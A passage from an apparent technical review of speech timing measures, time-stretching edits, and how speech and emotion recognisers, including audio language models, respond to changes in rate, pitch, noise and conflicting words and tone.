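Normal rates also differ between languages, so a rate that is ordinary in English is slow in Spanish. *Speech-induced suppression during natural dialogues* cites averages of 5.18 syllables a second for Mandarin, 6.19 for English and 7.82 for Spanish.

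None of these measures describes rhythm. The normalised pairwise variability index, or nPVI, does so by comparing each duration with the next:

nPVI = 100 × mean of |d1 − d2| / ((d1 + d2) / 2)

Here d1 and d2 are the durations of neighbouring syllables, though many studies use vowels instead. For syllables of 100, 200 and 100 milliseconds, each of the two pairs differs by 100 and averages 150, so the index is 66.7. If all syllables are equally long, the index is 0.

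The normalized pairwise variability index (nPVI) depends on the order of syllable durations. Durations of 100, 200, 100 and 200 milliseconds give an nPVI of 66.7, while 100, 100, 200 and 200 give 22.2, although both sequences have the same average and standard deviation.

The table shows what several edits do to the three-syllable example.

| Edit | Speaking rate | Articulation rate | Pause share | nPVI |
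|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (100, 200, 100 ms) | 7.5 per second | 7.5 per second | 0% | 66.7 |
| Stretch everything twofold | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0% | 66.7 |
| Stretch only the middle syllable to 300 ms | 6 | 6 | 0% | 100 |
| Stretch only the outer syllables to 200 ms | 5 | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Insert a pause of 400 ms | 3.75 | 7.5 | 50% | 66.7 |

Stretching everything twofold doubles both the differences and the averages, so the index stays the same. Only edits that treat syllables unequally can change it. The twofold stretch and the inserted pause give the same speaking rate, so a system that measures only rate can't distinguish slow speech from speech with a long hesitation.

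Small errors in locating syllable boundaries can affect nPVI as much as a deliberate edit. If an aligner puts the first boundary 20 milliseconds late, syllable durations of 100, 200 and 100 milliseconds become 120, 180 and 100, and the index falls from 66.7 to 48.6 while the speaking rate stays the same.

### Stretching a whole recording

PSOLA and the phase vocoder can change the duration of speech without changing its pitch, although both can also change pitch. PSOLA repeats some vocal fold cycles to slow speech down, or drops some to speed it up, and keeps the spacing between cycles the same, which preserves the pitch. The phase vocoder performs only the first step of its pitch shift, which changes the recording's length but not its pitch.

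Each method leaves audible traces. Repeating short pieces of an "s" can add a faint buzz, because the repetition gives random noise a regular pattern. A phase vocoder tends to smear sudden sounds, so a crisp "t" softens and the voice can seem to come from a small, echoing room. Larger timing changes make both problems worse.

Stretching or compressing speech, even perfectly, alters timing cues that distinguish consonants. In English, the delay between the lips opening and the vocal folds starting to vibrate helps distinguish "p" from "b". Compressing speech threefold shortens a 60-millisecond delay to 20 milliseconds, which is closer to that of a "b". Listeners partly compensate by judging durations against the speed of the surrounding speech.

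Uniform compression also differs from natural fast speech. Janse (2000) reports in *Intelligibility of time-compressed speech* that people speaking quickly shorten unstressed syllables more than stressed ones. If a stressed syllable lasts 200 milliseconds and an unstressed one 100, halving both keeps the index at 66.7, whereas a hurried speaker might produce 140 and 40, which gives 111. A rhythm measure could therefore reveal the edit. Copying the natural pattern doesn't necessarily make compressed speech easier to understand, however. Janse cites an experiment in which it brought no improvement.

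### Stretching one part of a sentence

Stretching part of an utterance changes its rhythm and can change which word people hear. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026) randomly varied the speed of the phrase "I heard them say", followed by a word halfway between "pill" and "peel". Slowing the early part of the phrase made listeners more likely to hear "pill", which usually has a shorter vowel than "peel", because the final vowel then seemed short by comparison. Slowing the last 100 to 200 milliseconds before the word made them more likely to hear "peel". The pattern was almost the same for speakers of English, French, Mandarin and Japanese.

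When the words were clearly pronounced, 25 French speakers recognised "peel" 76.8% of the time at normal speed. Speeding up the early part and slowing the end raised this to 98.4%, and the reverse edit lowered it to 43.2%. The edits hardly affected native English speakers in quiet, but did affect them when the researchers added distortion, echoes and crowd noise. People seem to use timing when they can't rely on the formants, so these edits should matter more on a bad phone line than in a laboratory.

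Local edits need accurate boundaries. If a stretch meant for a vowel starts too early, it also lengthens the consonant before it and may turn "ba" into something like "wa". An abrupt change of speed can also be audible, so Tuttösí and colleagues faded the stretch in and out over about six speech sounds.

### Inserting pauses

An editor can add a pause without stretching any sound, but cutting in the middle of a wave makes a click. Hearing Health & Technology Matters' *Time Compressed Speech* explains that when an editor joins two pieces of sound, matching their phase and amplitude removes the click. To insert silence, editors usually cut where the wave crosses zero. Digital silence can still sound odd because the room's background noise suddenly disappears.

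A long pause can also change what a voice system does, since many systems treat silence as the end of an utterance. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on whispered speech and found that the share of missing words fell from 27.6% to 21.2% when Zoom's system waited 5 seconds instead of 600 milliseconds before closing a segment. A pause in the middle of a command could therefore split it into two parts that may mean something different from the full command.

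### What timing conveys about emotion

Aroused speakers tend to talk faster and pause less, so speed, like pitch, indicates arousal better than valence. Acted sad speech is often slow, but someone who is crying may speak in quick bursts with long pauses, which lower the speaking rate while the articulation rate stays high.

These patterns depend on the kind of recording. When actors repeat a fixed sentence, the intended syllables stay the same, so a difference in speed probably reflects the performance. In conversation, people also slow down or pause to find a word, read out a number or let someone else speak. A system that has learned from actors to link a high proportion of pauses with sadness may therefore misclassify a speaker who is only thinking.

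Listeners can attach social meaning to speaking speed even when the speaker has no emotion. Tuttösí and colleagues asked 56 French speakers to rate synthetic English sentences, and the listeners rated uniformly slowed speech as less natural, less respectful and less encouraging than the faster versions. Slowing a voice to make it sound calm could therefore make it sound patronising.

The effect of changing syllable timing can depend on the language. In Japanese, "kado" with a short "a" means "corner" and with a long one means "card", so stretching a vowel for expression can change the word. *Non-native listener perceptual similarity ratings as a measure of L2 speech production* measured how rate and rhythm affected judgements of how alike two spoken sentences sounded. Together, rate and rhythm accounted for 23% of the variation in these judgements for French, 22% for German and 14% for Indonesian,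 and the rhythm measures that mattered differed by language. This gives a reason to doubt that a rhythm measure tuned on one language will mean the same in another, although the ratings were of similarity rather than emotion.

### How recognisers handle faster and slower speech

Speech recognisers usually lose accuracy when speech gets faster. *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of research discussions in several accents, reports that speeding up recordings by 50% raised Whisper's word error rate from 18.2% to 26.0% for Australian speakers and from 9.6% to 14.8% for Indian speakers. White noise raised these rates to 22.5% and 14.7%. *PAREDA* concludes that speed is a dominant problem, which fits the Australian results better than the Indian ones, where noise had almost the same effect.

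*AI-Guided Learning* (2026) compared online listeners with a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser at speeds from a quarter of normal to double. Above normal speed, their performance had a correlation of 0.99, which *AI-Guided Learning* uses to justify replacing listeners with the recogniser. The correlation isn't enough to justify this, because over a handful of speeds it mostly shows that both got worse as speech got faster, and they could still have misheard different words. When speech was slower than normal, listeners coped much better than the recogniser.

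Tuttösí and colleagues synthesised sentences with easily confused words and compared uniform slowing with slowing only the words that contain long vowels, such as "peel". For French listeners, selective slowing cut errors on sentences with two such words from 24.3% to 15.2%. For Whisper, selective slowing barely helped, and uniform slowing worked best, cutting errors on the target words from 21.4% to 16.4%. Some of Whisper's gain may come from returning to a more familiar speed, because the original sentences were a third faster than the synthesiser's default.

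### Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel's comparison

Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, made a much broader comparison. They collected ways of distorting speech from hearing experiments going back to 1950 and applied them to recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They then gave the results to four recognisers:

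| Recogniser | Type of network | Input |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | Recurrent | MFCCs |
| Silero | Convolutional | Spectrogram |
| Fairseq-S2T | Transformer | Log-mel spectrogram |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Convolutional and transformer | Waveform |

All four networks got about 80% of the words right on undistorted recordings. Adolfi and colleagues plotted each network's errors against the strength of each distortion and compared the shape of the curve by eye with published curves for people. This method can show that people and networks fail under similar conditions, but not that they are equally accurate.

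The speed changes covered 40 values, from four times slower to four times faster. Errors were lowest at normal speed and rose more steeply when the audio was compressed than when it was stretched. People's errors follow the same pattern.

Local reversal cuts speech into equal pieces and plays each one backwards. People understand the result perfectly when the pieces last 5 to 50 milliseconds, and partly when they last more than 100 milliseconds. The networks showed a very similar pattern. The acoustic features may explain some of this agreement, because reversing all the samples in a frame changes the phases but not the strength of any frequency. How long the pieces can be before speech becomes unintelligible also depends on the material, and *Perceptual restoration of locally time-reversed speech* finds that Japanese words remain intelligible with especially long reversed pieces.

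Shuffling the samples within each piece is more destructive because it also scrambles the spectrum. All the networks failed once the pieces reached about 2 milliseconds, as people do. The networks also performed like people on two kinds of noise-based speech, including the mixed-envelope sounds of Smith and colleagues.

The networks diverged when Adolfi and colleagues replaced half of the pieces with silence or covered them with noise. People understand such speech well when the interruptions last roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, less well when they are somewhat shorter, and better again when they are very short. Only wav2vec 2.0 came close to the human pattern.

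Adolfi and colleagues interpret the similarities between networks and people cautiously. If the information in speech is concentrated at certain timescales, any good recogniser will fail when a distortion destroys the information there, however the recogniser works. Their most informative result is therefore one where every network differed from people in the same way.

### Silence that helps people but not networks

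Speech becomes unintelligible above about 15 syllables a second, according to *Beyond acoustics* (2024), though listeners vary widely. Gransier and colleagues played sentences at 15.6 syllables a second to 14 young adults, who recognised between 12.5% and 84.4% of the key words.

Adding silences can make heavily time-compressed speech easier to understand. In *On the Possible Role of Brain Rhythms in Speech Perception*, Ghitza and Greenberg (2009) compressed synthetic sentences to a third of their length, cut them into 40-millisecond pieces and put a silence after each piece. The sentences were grammatical but meaningless, so that listeners couldn't guess words from the context. Errors fell from about 50% without silences to about 20% with regular 80-millisecond silences, then rose again with longer ones.

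Each 40-millisecond piece came from 120 milliseconds of the original, so adding 80 milliseconds of silence restores the original pace. The silences contain no information about the words. Longer silences helped less, which suggests that the benefit didn't come only from giving listeners more time to think. Irregular silences with the same average length also helped less, which suggests that the rhythm matters.

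Ghitza and Greenberg tested only five listeners, but later experiments confirm the basic effect. Gransier and colleagues added 100 milliseconds of silence between syllables, which slowed the rhythm from 15.6 to 6.1 syllables a second and raised scores by about 23 points. Listeners still scored far below the 99.8% they reached with sentences compressed only to 6.6 syllables a second. Adding silence can't restore sounds that compression has made too short to identify.

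In *The role of syllabic rhythm in speech perception across languages*, De la Cruz-Pavía, Villegas and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 24 French and 24 Japanese speakers. French listeners improved with silences of 20 to 120 milliseconds. Japanese listeners didn't improve, and long silences made them worse. This may be because Japanese rhythm is based on units shorter than a syllable. The length of the pieces also mattered. French listeners gained nothing from silences between 160-millisecond pieces, and long silences between pieces of 4 or 8 milliseconds made them less accurate.

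Adolfi and colleagues tested four networks on speech with the same kind of edit. In all four, errors rose steadily as the silences grew and didn't dip when the speech returned to its original pace. Trying other compression factors and piece lengths didn't produce a dip either.

In an undergraduate thesis, *A comparison of Wav2Vec 2.0 and humans in handling frequency shifted speech*, Dargan (2023) objects that the graph and the text in Adolfi and colleagues' paper disagree about whether more silence raised or lowered the errors. The dip is missing either way. Dargan also found a partial recovery in wav2vec 2.0, but used only ten recordings, whereas Adolfi and colleagues used the whole test set. The objection that people and networks were never tested on the same sentences is stronger, because audiobook sentences give much more context than Ghitza and Greenberg's nonsense sentences.

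It is unclear why the networks fail. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that the networks lack something the brain has, such as internal rhythms that synchronize with syllables, and predict that different training or larger networks wouldn't solve the problem. They didn't train a network on speech with inserted silences, so this remains a guess. A simpler possibility is that each silence followed by a sudden sound resembles a "p", "t" or "k", and the networks had never learned to ignore dozens of these false consonants in a sentence.

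Models with built-in rhythms give the brain explanation some support. Dogonasheva, Doelling and colleagues (2025) built a model of the auditory cortex that combines several brain rhythms with predictions about the coming words. According to *The story behind our study on rhythm-based speech processing*, the model explains why adding silences makes compressed speech intelligible again. However, it is a theory of hearing and hasn't been shown to work as a practical speech recogniser.

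Chandravadia and Imam (2026), in *Neural rhythms as priors of speech computations*, trained a network of 256 oscillators to recognise spoken digits. It reached 89% accuracy, while a similar network without oscillators reached 5%. Guessing among ten digits would give 10%, so the comparison network had learned nothing and is a very weak baseline. Doubling or halving the speed of speech reduced the oscillator network's performance by about 20%, so a network with built-in rhythms can still be affected by changes of tempo.

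It is unclear whether current recognisers still fail on speech with inserted silences. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) found that newer audio models had difficulty with time-warped or broken-up speech that people could follow, but it didn't isolate the effect of restoring a rhythm. The four networks that Adolfi and colleagues tested are now old, and recognisers trained on far more varied audio may do better. If recognisers still fail where people don't, someone could use this to make speech that people partly understand but automatic transcription misses, the reverse of a hidden voice command.

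## Which features emotion recognisers depend on

Pitch, loudness, timing and spectral shape all vary with emotion, but a recogniser may rely on only some of them. Raising the pitch of a recording changes a system's output only if the system uses pitch or a feature that changes with it. Classifiers built on hand-made features are easier to examine than neural networks. Audio language models, which take both audio and text as input, may base their answers mostly on the speaker's words.

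### How eGeMAPS turns 25 measurements into 88 parameters

The eGeMAPS set grew out of a 2013 meeting of voice researchers in Geneva. Different laboratories used different features, or computed the same feature in different ways, so they often couldn't compare results. Some used sets of more than 6,000 parameters, which made it almost impossible to see why a classifier worked. With sets that large, a classifier can also easily fit chance patterns in a small collection of training data.

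Eyben and colleagues chose features by three criteria: whether emotion could be expected to change them physically, whether earlier studies had used them successfully, and whether they mattered in theory. The first criterion rests on the argument that emotion changes bodily arousal and muscle tension, which alter breathing, vocal fold vibration and the shape of the vocal tract.

The set starts with 25 frame measurements:

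| Group | Measurements | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch and voice quality | F0, jitter, shimmer, harmonics-to-noise ratio | 4 |
| Loudness | Estimated loudness | 1 |
| Formants | Frequency, width and relative strength of the first three | 9 |
| Balance of low and high frequencies | Alpha ratio, Hammarberg index, two spectral slopes, two comparisons of the first harmonic with higher ones | 6 |
| Spectral shape and change | MFCCs 1 to 4, spectral flux | 5 |

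The harmonics-to-noise ratio is low in a breathy or hoarse voice. The Hammarberg index compares the strongest peak below 2,000 Hz with the strongest between 2,000 and 5,000 Hz. Spectral flux measures how much the spectrum changes from one frame to the next.

Functionals then turn these into 88 numbers per recording:

| Step | Parameters added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and relative variation of all 25 | 50 | 50 |
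| Eight more statistics each for pitch and loudness | 16 | 66 |
| MFCCs and flux again, in voiced frames only | 10 | 76 |
| Means of five spectral measurements in unvoiced frames | 5 | 81 |
| Timing, such as loudness peaks per second | 6 | 87 |
| Overall sound level | 1 | 88 |

Relative variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so for pitch it depends on how high the voice is. The set measures pitch in semitones above 27.5 Hz, which puts 110 Hz at 24 semitones and 220 Hz at 36. If a voice has a mean pitch of 24 semitones and a standard deviation of 3, its relative variation is 3/24, or 0.125. Shifting the recording up an octave lowers this to 3/36, or 0.083, although the melody of the sentence stays the same. The shift also changes the mean and three percentiles of pitch, and it can disturb the formant measurements because it moves the harmonics. A single edit can therefore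 change many of the 88 parameters.

### Arousal and valence in the 2016 evaluation

Emotion datasets often contain far more of one emotion than another, so plain accuracy can mislead. Researchers usually report balanced recall instead, also called unweighted average recall:

balanced recall = (1/K) · Σ (correct answers for class k / recordings of class k), summed over K classes

If a test has 90 neutral recordings and 10 angry ones, a system that labels every recording neutral has an accuracy of 90%. Its balanced recall is the average of 100% for neutral and 0% for angry, or 50%, which is the same as guessing between two classes.

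Eyben and colleagues reduced the labels of several datasets to two questions: whether arousal was low or high, and whether valence was negative or positive. They trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, and tested them on speakers left out of the training data. Across five datasets, the average balanced recall was as follows:

| Feature set | Parameters | Arousal | Valence |
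|---|---|---|---|
| GeMAPS, the basic version | 62 | 79.6% | 65.3% |
| eGeMAPS | 88 | 79.7% | 66.4% |
| 2009 competition set | 384 | 76.1% | 64.9% |
| 2013 competition set | 6,373 | 78.0% | 67.2% |

These results are old, but they show that a few well-chosen measurements can perform well. The small set's lead on arousal depends partly on how the scores were combined, since each figure is an average over nine classifier settings. When Eyben and colleagues took the best setting for each dataset, the larger sets usually scored higher. On valence in acted German speech, for example, the 6,373-parameter set reached 86.7% and eGeMAPS 78.1%.

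Every feature set did much worse on valence than on arousal. The gap for eGeMAPS is 13.3 points, which may be too small because the two tasks are identical in one of the five datasets. That dataset records how interested people were in a product presentation, and its labels separate bored speakers from all the others on both scales. Across the other four datasets, the gap would average nearly 17 points.

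The extra parameters in eGeMAPS, mainly MFCCs and spectral flux, improved valence recognition by 1.1 points but arousal recognition by only 0.1. This fits earlier findings that spectral shape helps indicate valence. Larger feature sets did better still on valence, which suggests that eGeMAPS omits some useful information about it.

The scores in the table come from features normalised separately for each speaker, which requires several recordings of that person. A system processing a new speaker's voice for the first time can't distinguish excitement from a naturally high pitch.

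### Which features classifiers find most useful

Kaloga and Kodrasi started with 6,373 parameters and trained four kinds of classifier on each of six datasets. The contribution of each parameter to these classifiers' decisions can be measured. For each dataset, they ranked the parameters by their median contribution across the four classifiers, then retrained the classifiers on only the highest-ranked ones. The top 6%, about 380 parameters, did at least as well as the full set on all six datasets.

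Besides pitch and loudness, the most useful measurements included the probability that a frame is voiced, the lower MFCCs, the harmonics-to-noise ratio, and the frequencies below which a quarter or half of the sound's energy lies. Half of the top-ranked parameters came from 16 of the 65 underlying measurements.

The choice of individual statistics varied much more across the datasets. Their six lists of about 380 parameters each contained 1,687 different ones, so most parameters appeared in only one list. Part of this variation is harmless, because two parameters that carry the same information can replace each other. Still, an attacker or tester who knows only that a classifier "uses pitch" doesn't know whether it uses the average, the range or the slope.

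A ranking also depends on which features researchers include. Altheneyan and Alhadlaq (2025), in *Feature selection for emotion recognition in speech*, compared ways of choosing among 170 features. Keeping the 120 that shared the most information with the emotion labels gave 64.7% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for all 170. Their list has MFCCs, energy and several musical features but no F0 contour, so it can't show how important a pitch contour is.

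Recording conditions can change the ranking too. Eyben and colleagues cite work in which noise and echoes made pitch, loudness and voice quality less useful and spectral shape more useful. They suggest that background sound makes the first three harder to measure accurately.

Changing a feature with high importance may not change a classifier's output. For example, a classifier that relies heavily on pitch may still recognise anger from loudness and spectral tilt after someone lowers the pitch. Measuring the effect of changing a feature requires editing recordings.

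### Changing one property at a time

In *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications*, Tran, Kashyap and Pathirana (2026) trained networks on clean recordings and tested them on altered ones. They were mainly interested in a network whose first layer simulates a small quantum circuit, but they also tested an ordinary convolutional network. Both used log-mel spectrograms. The emotional speech came from TESS, a dataset in which two women say "Say the word ..." followed by one of 200 words, in seven emotional states.

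Both networks were almost perfect on clean recordings. The table gives the emotion, or one of the emotions, whose recognition worsened most under the strongest version of each change.

| Change | Emotions most affected | Most robust emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Neutral | Sad, happy, angry |
| Pitch shift | Happy | Disgust |
| Moving the speech earlier or later | Most emotions | Fear |
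| Speed change | Disgust, happy, pleasant surprise | Angry, fear, sad |

Noise cut the ordinary network's accuracy on neutral speech from 99.9% to 28.5%, and the quantum-style network's to 5.5%. Both networks mostly mislabelled it as sad. Tran and colleagues think the noise hid the flat spectrum of neutral speech, which resembles that of sad speech. Pitch shifts lowered accuracy on happy speech to 69.7% and 78.1%, which they attribute to the importance of raised pitch in making speech sound happy.

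The explanation for "happy" is plausible, but the pitch shifts were tiny. Most were smaller than half a semitone, which would change a 200 Hz voice by no more than about 6 Hz. That is around a tenth of the distance between neighbouring bands in the network's input at that frequency. People's pitch varies far more from one happy sentence to the next. The software that shifted the pitch uses a phase vocoder, which also smears sudden sounds, so the networks may have been responding to the smearing. Passing recordings through the same software without changing their pitch would separate the two explanations.

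The timing results also need careful interpretation. Moving a sentence within its clip lowered accuracy by 20 to 50 percentage points, even though the speech itself was unchanged except for any sound the move cut off. Every TESS sentence starts with the same three words, so the networks had probably learned to expect certain sounds at certain positions. They also tended to label the moved clips "fear", which makes fear look more robust than it is. In the speed test, the software cut slowed recordings back to their original length, which removed their endings.

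Other tests give different rankings of emotions. When Derington and colleagues added weaker white noise, one large model mistook anger for neutral speech. How noise affects a particular emotion therefore seems to depend on the model and its training data, so a rule such as "noise hides neutral speech" may not hold for another system.

Accuracy also depends on the type of noise. In *Explainable Transformer-CNN Fusion for Noise-Robust Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chakrabarty, Bishwas and Chatterjee (2025) combined a wav2vec 2.0 model with a small network that received MFCCs, energy and the rate at which the waveform crosses zero. At the highest noise level, the combined model reached 93.2% accuracy in white noise but 82.8% in the sound of a crowded fish market, where the voices carry emotions of their own.

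When Chakrabarty and colleagues added noise, the accuracy of the wav2vec 2.0 part on its own fell from 89.3% to 84.9%, while that of the part with hand-made features fell only from 93.9% to 91.7%. This is some evidence that simple measurements can be more stable than learned ones. But the wav2vec 2.0 part was also less accurate on clean speech, which is surprising for a much larger model, so it may have been poorly tuned. Their method also adds noisy copies to the training data, which could explain why noise did much less damage here than to neutral speech in Tran and colleagues' test.

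### Acted speech and familiar voices

Near-perfect scores on acted speech can come from recognising the speakers' habits. If the same woman appears in both the training and the test data, a classifier can learn that her happy voice is around one pitch and her sad voice around another, which doesn't help it recognise emotion in anyone else's speech.

TESS shows how large the effect can be. Tran and colleagues trained on 65% of the clips, and each of the two women recorded half, so the training set must have included both. Kaloga and Kodrasi trained on one woman and tested on the other, and their six classifiers scored between 57% and 70%, even though they had one fewer emotion to distinguish. The two studies used different classifiers, but a simple convolutional network reached nearly 100% on voices from its training set, so a better model probably explains little of the gap.

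A network that has learned two people's voices in this much detail could be unusually sensitive to tiny changes in pitch. Tran and colleagues' test, in which "happy" was easily disrupted, may therefore overstate how sensitive a recogniser trained on thousands of speakers would be.

Altheneyan and Alhadlaq also divided their recordings at random, without keeping each speaker's recordings in the same set. They made two altered copies of each recording. If they made the copies before dividing the data, as the order of their steps suggests, versions of the same recording could appear in both sets.

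Acted speech is an easier test than unscripted speech, even when the speakers are separated. The Berlin dataset of acted German contains over 700 recorded sentences, but researchers usually use only the 494 whose emotion at least 80% of listeners could identify and which at least 60% found natural. This selection removes the ambiguous cases that occur in conversation. In Eyben and colleagues' evaluation, eGeMAPS scored 95.3% on arousal and 78.1% on valence for these recordings. For unscripted speech from a German talk show, it scored 75.3% on arousal and 54.1% on valence, which is barely better than guessing. Eyben and colleagues consider the talk show unrepresentative for valence, so the true gap may be smaller.

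### Why words help with valence

Self-supervised speech models learn by predicting short hidden stretches of a recording from the sound on either side. Some speech sounds tend to follow each other, which helps with prediction, so the model learns patterns that correspond to parts of words. It also learns about pitch and loudness, because they usually continue smoothly across a gap. The training doesn't label which information is linguistic and which is emotional.

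Words help a model predict emotion labels because the listeners who rate the clips hear the words too. A person can say "That was wonderful" and "That was terrible" with the same pitch, loudness and speed, but listeners will usually give the first a more positive valence. A model that picks up even a few such words can predict valence ratings better. Words should help less with arousal, which is easier to hear in the voice itself. A model can hardly identify a word from the 88 eGeMAPS parameters, which is probably one reason why classifiers that use them do so badly on valence.

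Using words as well as tone makes a system more accurate when the two agree, but can mislead it when they conflict. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* tests emotion recognisers on 378 English and Chinese clips in which tone and meaning contradict each other. It finds that existing models are vulnerable to these conflicts, and attributes this to a bias towards meaning or to features that mix meaning with tone. The set is small, with especially few clips of rarer emotions such as fear and disgust.

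How much prosody a model keeps depends on what its training rewards. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that turns recordings into lists of numbers for other systems to use. Adding spoken words paired with their transcriptions to its training data raised its keyword-spotting score by 76 points but lowered its emotion recognition score from about 35% to 21%.

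The model had probably dropped prosody because matching words to transcriptions didn't require it, not because it lacked the capacity to represent both. It was trained further on CREMA-D, where actors repeat the same 12 sentences in different emotions. The words give no clue to the emotion, so the model had to use the voice. Emotion recognition rose to 51%, well above where it had started, and keyword spotting lost only five points.

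Someone could also exploit a recogniser's use of words. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" while keeping the tone could change the valence it reports.

### Audio language models follow the words

Listeners can identify emotions in languages they don't speak more often than chance, according to research cited in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026), so the voice alone carries usable information. It is hard to tell from ordinary recordings whether audio language models use this information, because the words and the voice usually express the same emotion.

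In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) separated the emotion in the words from the emotion in the voice. They had GPT-4.5 write 104 sentences that were angry, happy, sad or neutral. Some name the emotion, as in "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", and others only imply it. Three speech synthesisers read every sentence in four emotional voices, imitating recordings of real speakers. This produced the 1,248 clips of the EMIS dataset.

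Corrêa and colleagues told four audio language models to judge only the tone of voice and ignore the meaning. The table shows how often the models' answers matched the voice and how often they matched the words when the sentence named an emotion. It covers only clips from F5-TTS, the synthesiser whose emotions listeners recognised best.

| System | Matched the voice | Matched the words |
|---|---|---|
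| DeSTA2 | 25.6% | 95.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.2% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26.2% | 98.7% |
| SALMONN | 26.9% | 80.9% |
| Emotion recogniser using only sound | 48.0% | 31.4% |

The 25% scores come from following the words, although guessing among four emotions would give about the same result. The voice and the words express the same emotion in a quarter of the clips, so a model that always followed the words would match the voice in exactly those clips and score 25%.

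Across all the sentences, Corrêa and colleagues measured how closely the models' answers were associated with the emotion in the words and the emotion in the voice, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association was 0.65 for the words and 0.08 for the voice. When the words were neutral, the voice had a little more influence on some models. Audio Flamingo 3's answers matched the emotion in the voice in 38% to 41% of those clips.

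The synthetic voices were a weakness of the test. Forty listeners identified the intended emotion in 39.4%, 58.1% and 62.0% of the clips, depending on the synthesiser, compared with 70.8% for real recordings. Many clips may not have conveyed the labelled emotion to anyone, so no model could be expected to score near 100% on the voice. Poor synthesis can't explain the whole result, however, because the recogniser that used only sound matched the voice's intended emotion about half the time on the same clips, though it had the advantage of training on the dataset that supplied the reference voices.

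Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) used human recordings in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*. Their LISTEN benchmark has 7,939 multiple-choice questions. Some are about speech whose words are neutral, match the voice or conflict with it, and others are about wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest overall average of the models tested. The last column is the score for always choosing the most common emotion in the voice.

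| Words | Transcript only | Recording only | Both | Most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96.6% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 16.9% |
| Match the voice | 38.8% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Conflict with the voice | 31.8% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| None | – | 15.7% | – | 32.6% |

The 96.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the transcripts in that column are neutral and the correct answer is always "neutral". In the next column, the same sentences are spoken in emotional voices, and the model scored twice as high as it would have by always giving the most common answer, so it was using some information from the voice. It still chose "neutral" far too often.

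Wordless sounds were harder, with all the models scoring between 15.7% and 22.7%. Each would have done better by always giving the most common answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly answered "neutral" on these sounds as well, though they contained no neutral words to mislead it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats "neutral" as a safe default when it has no text to rely on.

The conflicting speech came from sarcastic lines in television shows. When given the audio of these lines, the models often chose "ridicule" or "frustration", which they seldom did from the transcript alone. They may have detected the sarcasm without identifying the emotion behind it. Some questions were about the words and others about the voice, so the wording of the questions could also have contributed to the change.

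Adding a transcript can make a model worse at judging the voice. For neutral sentences, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.0% from the recording alone but 19.8% when it also received the transcript. A voice assistant that gives a model both the recording and the transcript could lose accuracy in the same way.

### When words and voice conflict in ordinary speech

EMIS and the sarcastic lines in LISTEN contain unusually strong conflicts. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, looked for milder ones in existing recordings. They placed the words and the voice of each clip on three scales: valence, arousal and dominance, which runs from feeling controlled to feeling in control. For the words, they averaged ratings from an emotional dictionary. For the voice, they used a wav2vec 2.0 model trained to predict the same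 three values. The distance between the two points measures the conflict:

d = √[ (v₁ − v₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (d₁ − d₂)² ]

Here v, a and d are valence, arousal and dominance, with 1 for the words and 2 for the voice. Jing and Laban converted this distance into a probability that the clip was conflicting. In a sample of scripted clips, the probability correlated at 0.65 with the judgements of two listeners, who agreed only moderately with each other.

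The recordings came from three datasets: scripted emotional sentences (eNTERFACE), the television series *Friends* (MELD) and unscripted online videos of people giving opinions (CMU-MOSEI). The main model was OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5, tested in June 2026. The table shows how its odds of error changed when the conflict score rose by one standard deviation. A value above 1 means more errors.

| Dataset | Transcript only | Transcript and recording |
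|---|---|---|
| Scripted sentences | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| *Friends* | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Online opinions | 1.22 | 1.20 |

The effect is modest. If a model normally makes errors on 10% of clips, multiplying the odds by 1.25 raises this to about 12%.

Jing and Laban argue that the model processes the voice but reconciles it poorly with the words. They reason that if the model ignored the voice, a conflict between the two would raise its errors no more with the recording than with the transcript alone. The results for the scripted sentences fit this argument well, but those for the online opinions don't, since conflict raised the errors just as much when the model was given only the transcript. Some of those transcripts may have been hard to interpret. For *Friends*, the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

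Their own checks also weaken the result. The effect disappeared for *Friends* when a second model measured the emotion in the voice, and for the online opinions when they counted unusable answers as errors. Qwen2.5-Omni and GLM-4-Voice, tested on smaller samples of these two datasets, showed no significant effect. The wav2vec 2.0 model that measured the voice may also respond to words, which would make some real conflicts look like agreement.

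Three ordinary classifiers that Jing and Laban trained on the six values in the formula reached between 85% and 96% accuracy, and did better on conflicting clips than on matching ones. They were tested only on the scripted sentences, each of which expresses one fixed emotion. A sentence's averaged dictionary ratings are the same three values whoever says it, so a trained classifier could learn which values belong to which sentence and largely ignore the voice. The language models had no such training. This result doesn't show that supervised emotion recognisers handle conflict well in general, and the vulnerability found in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* suggests that many do not.

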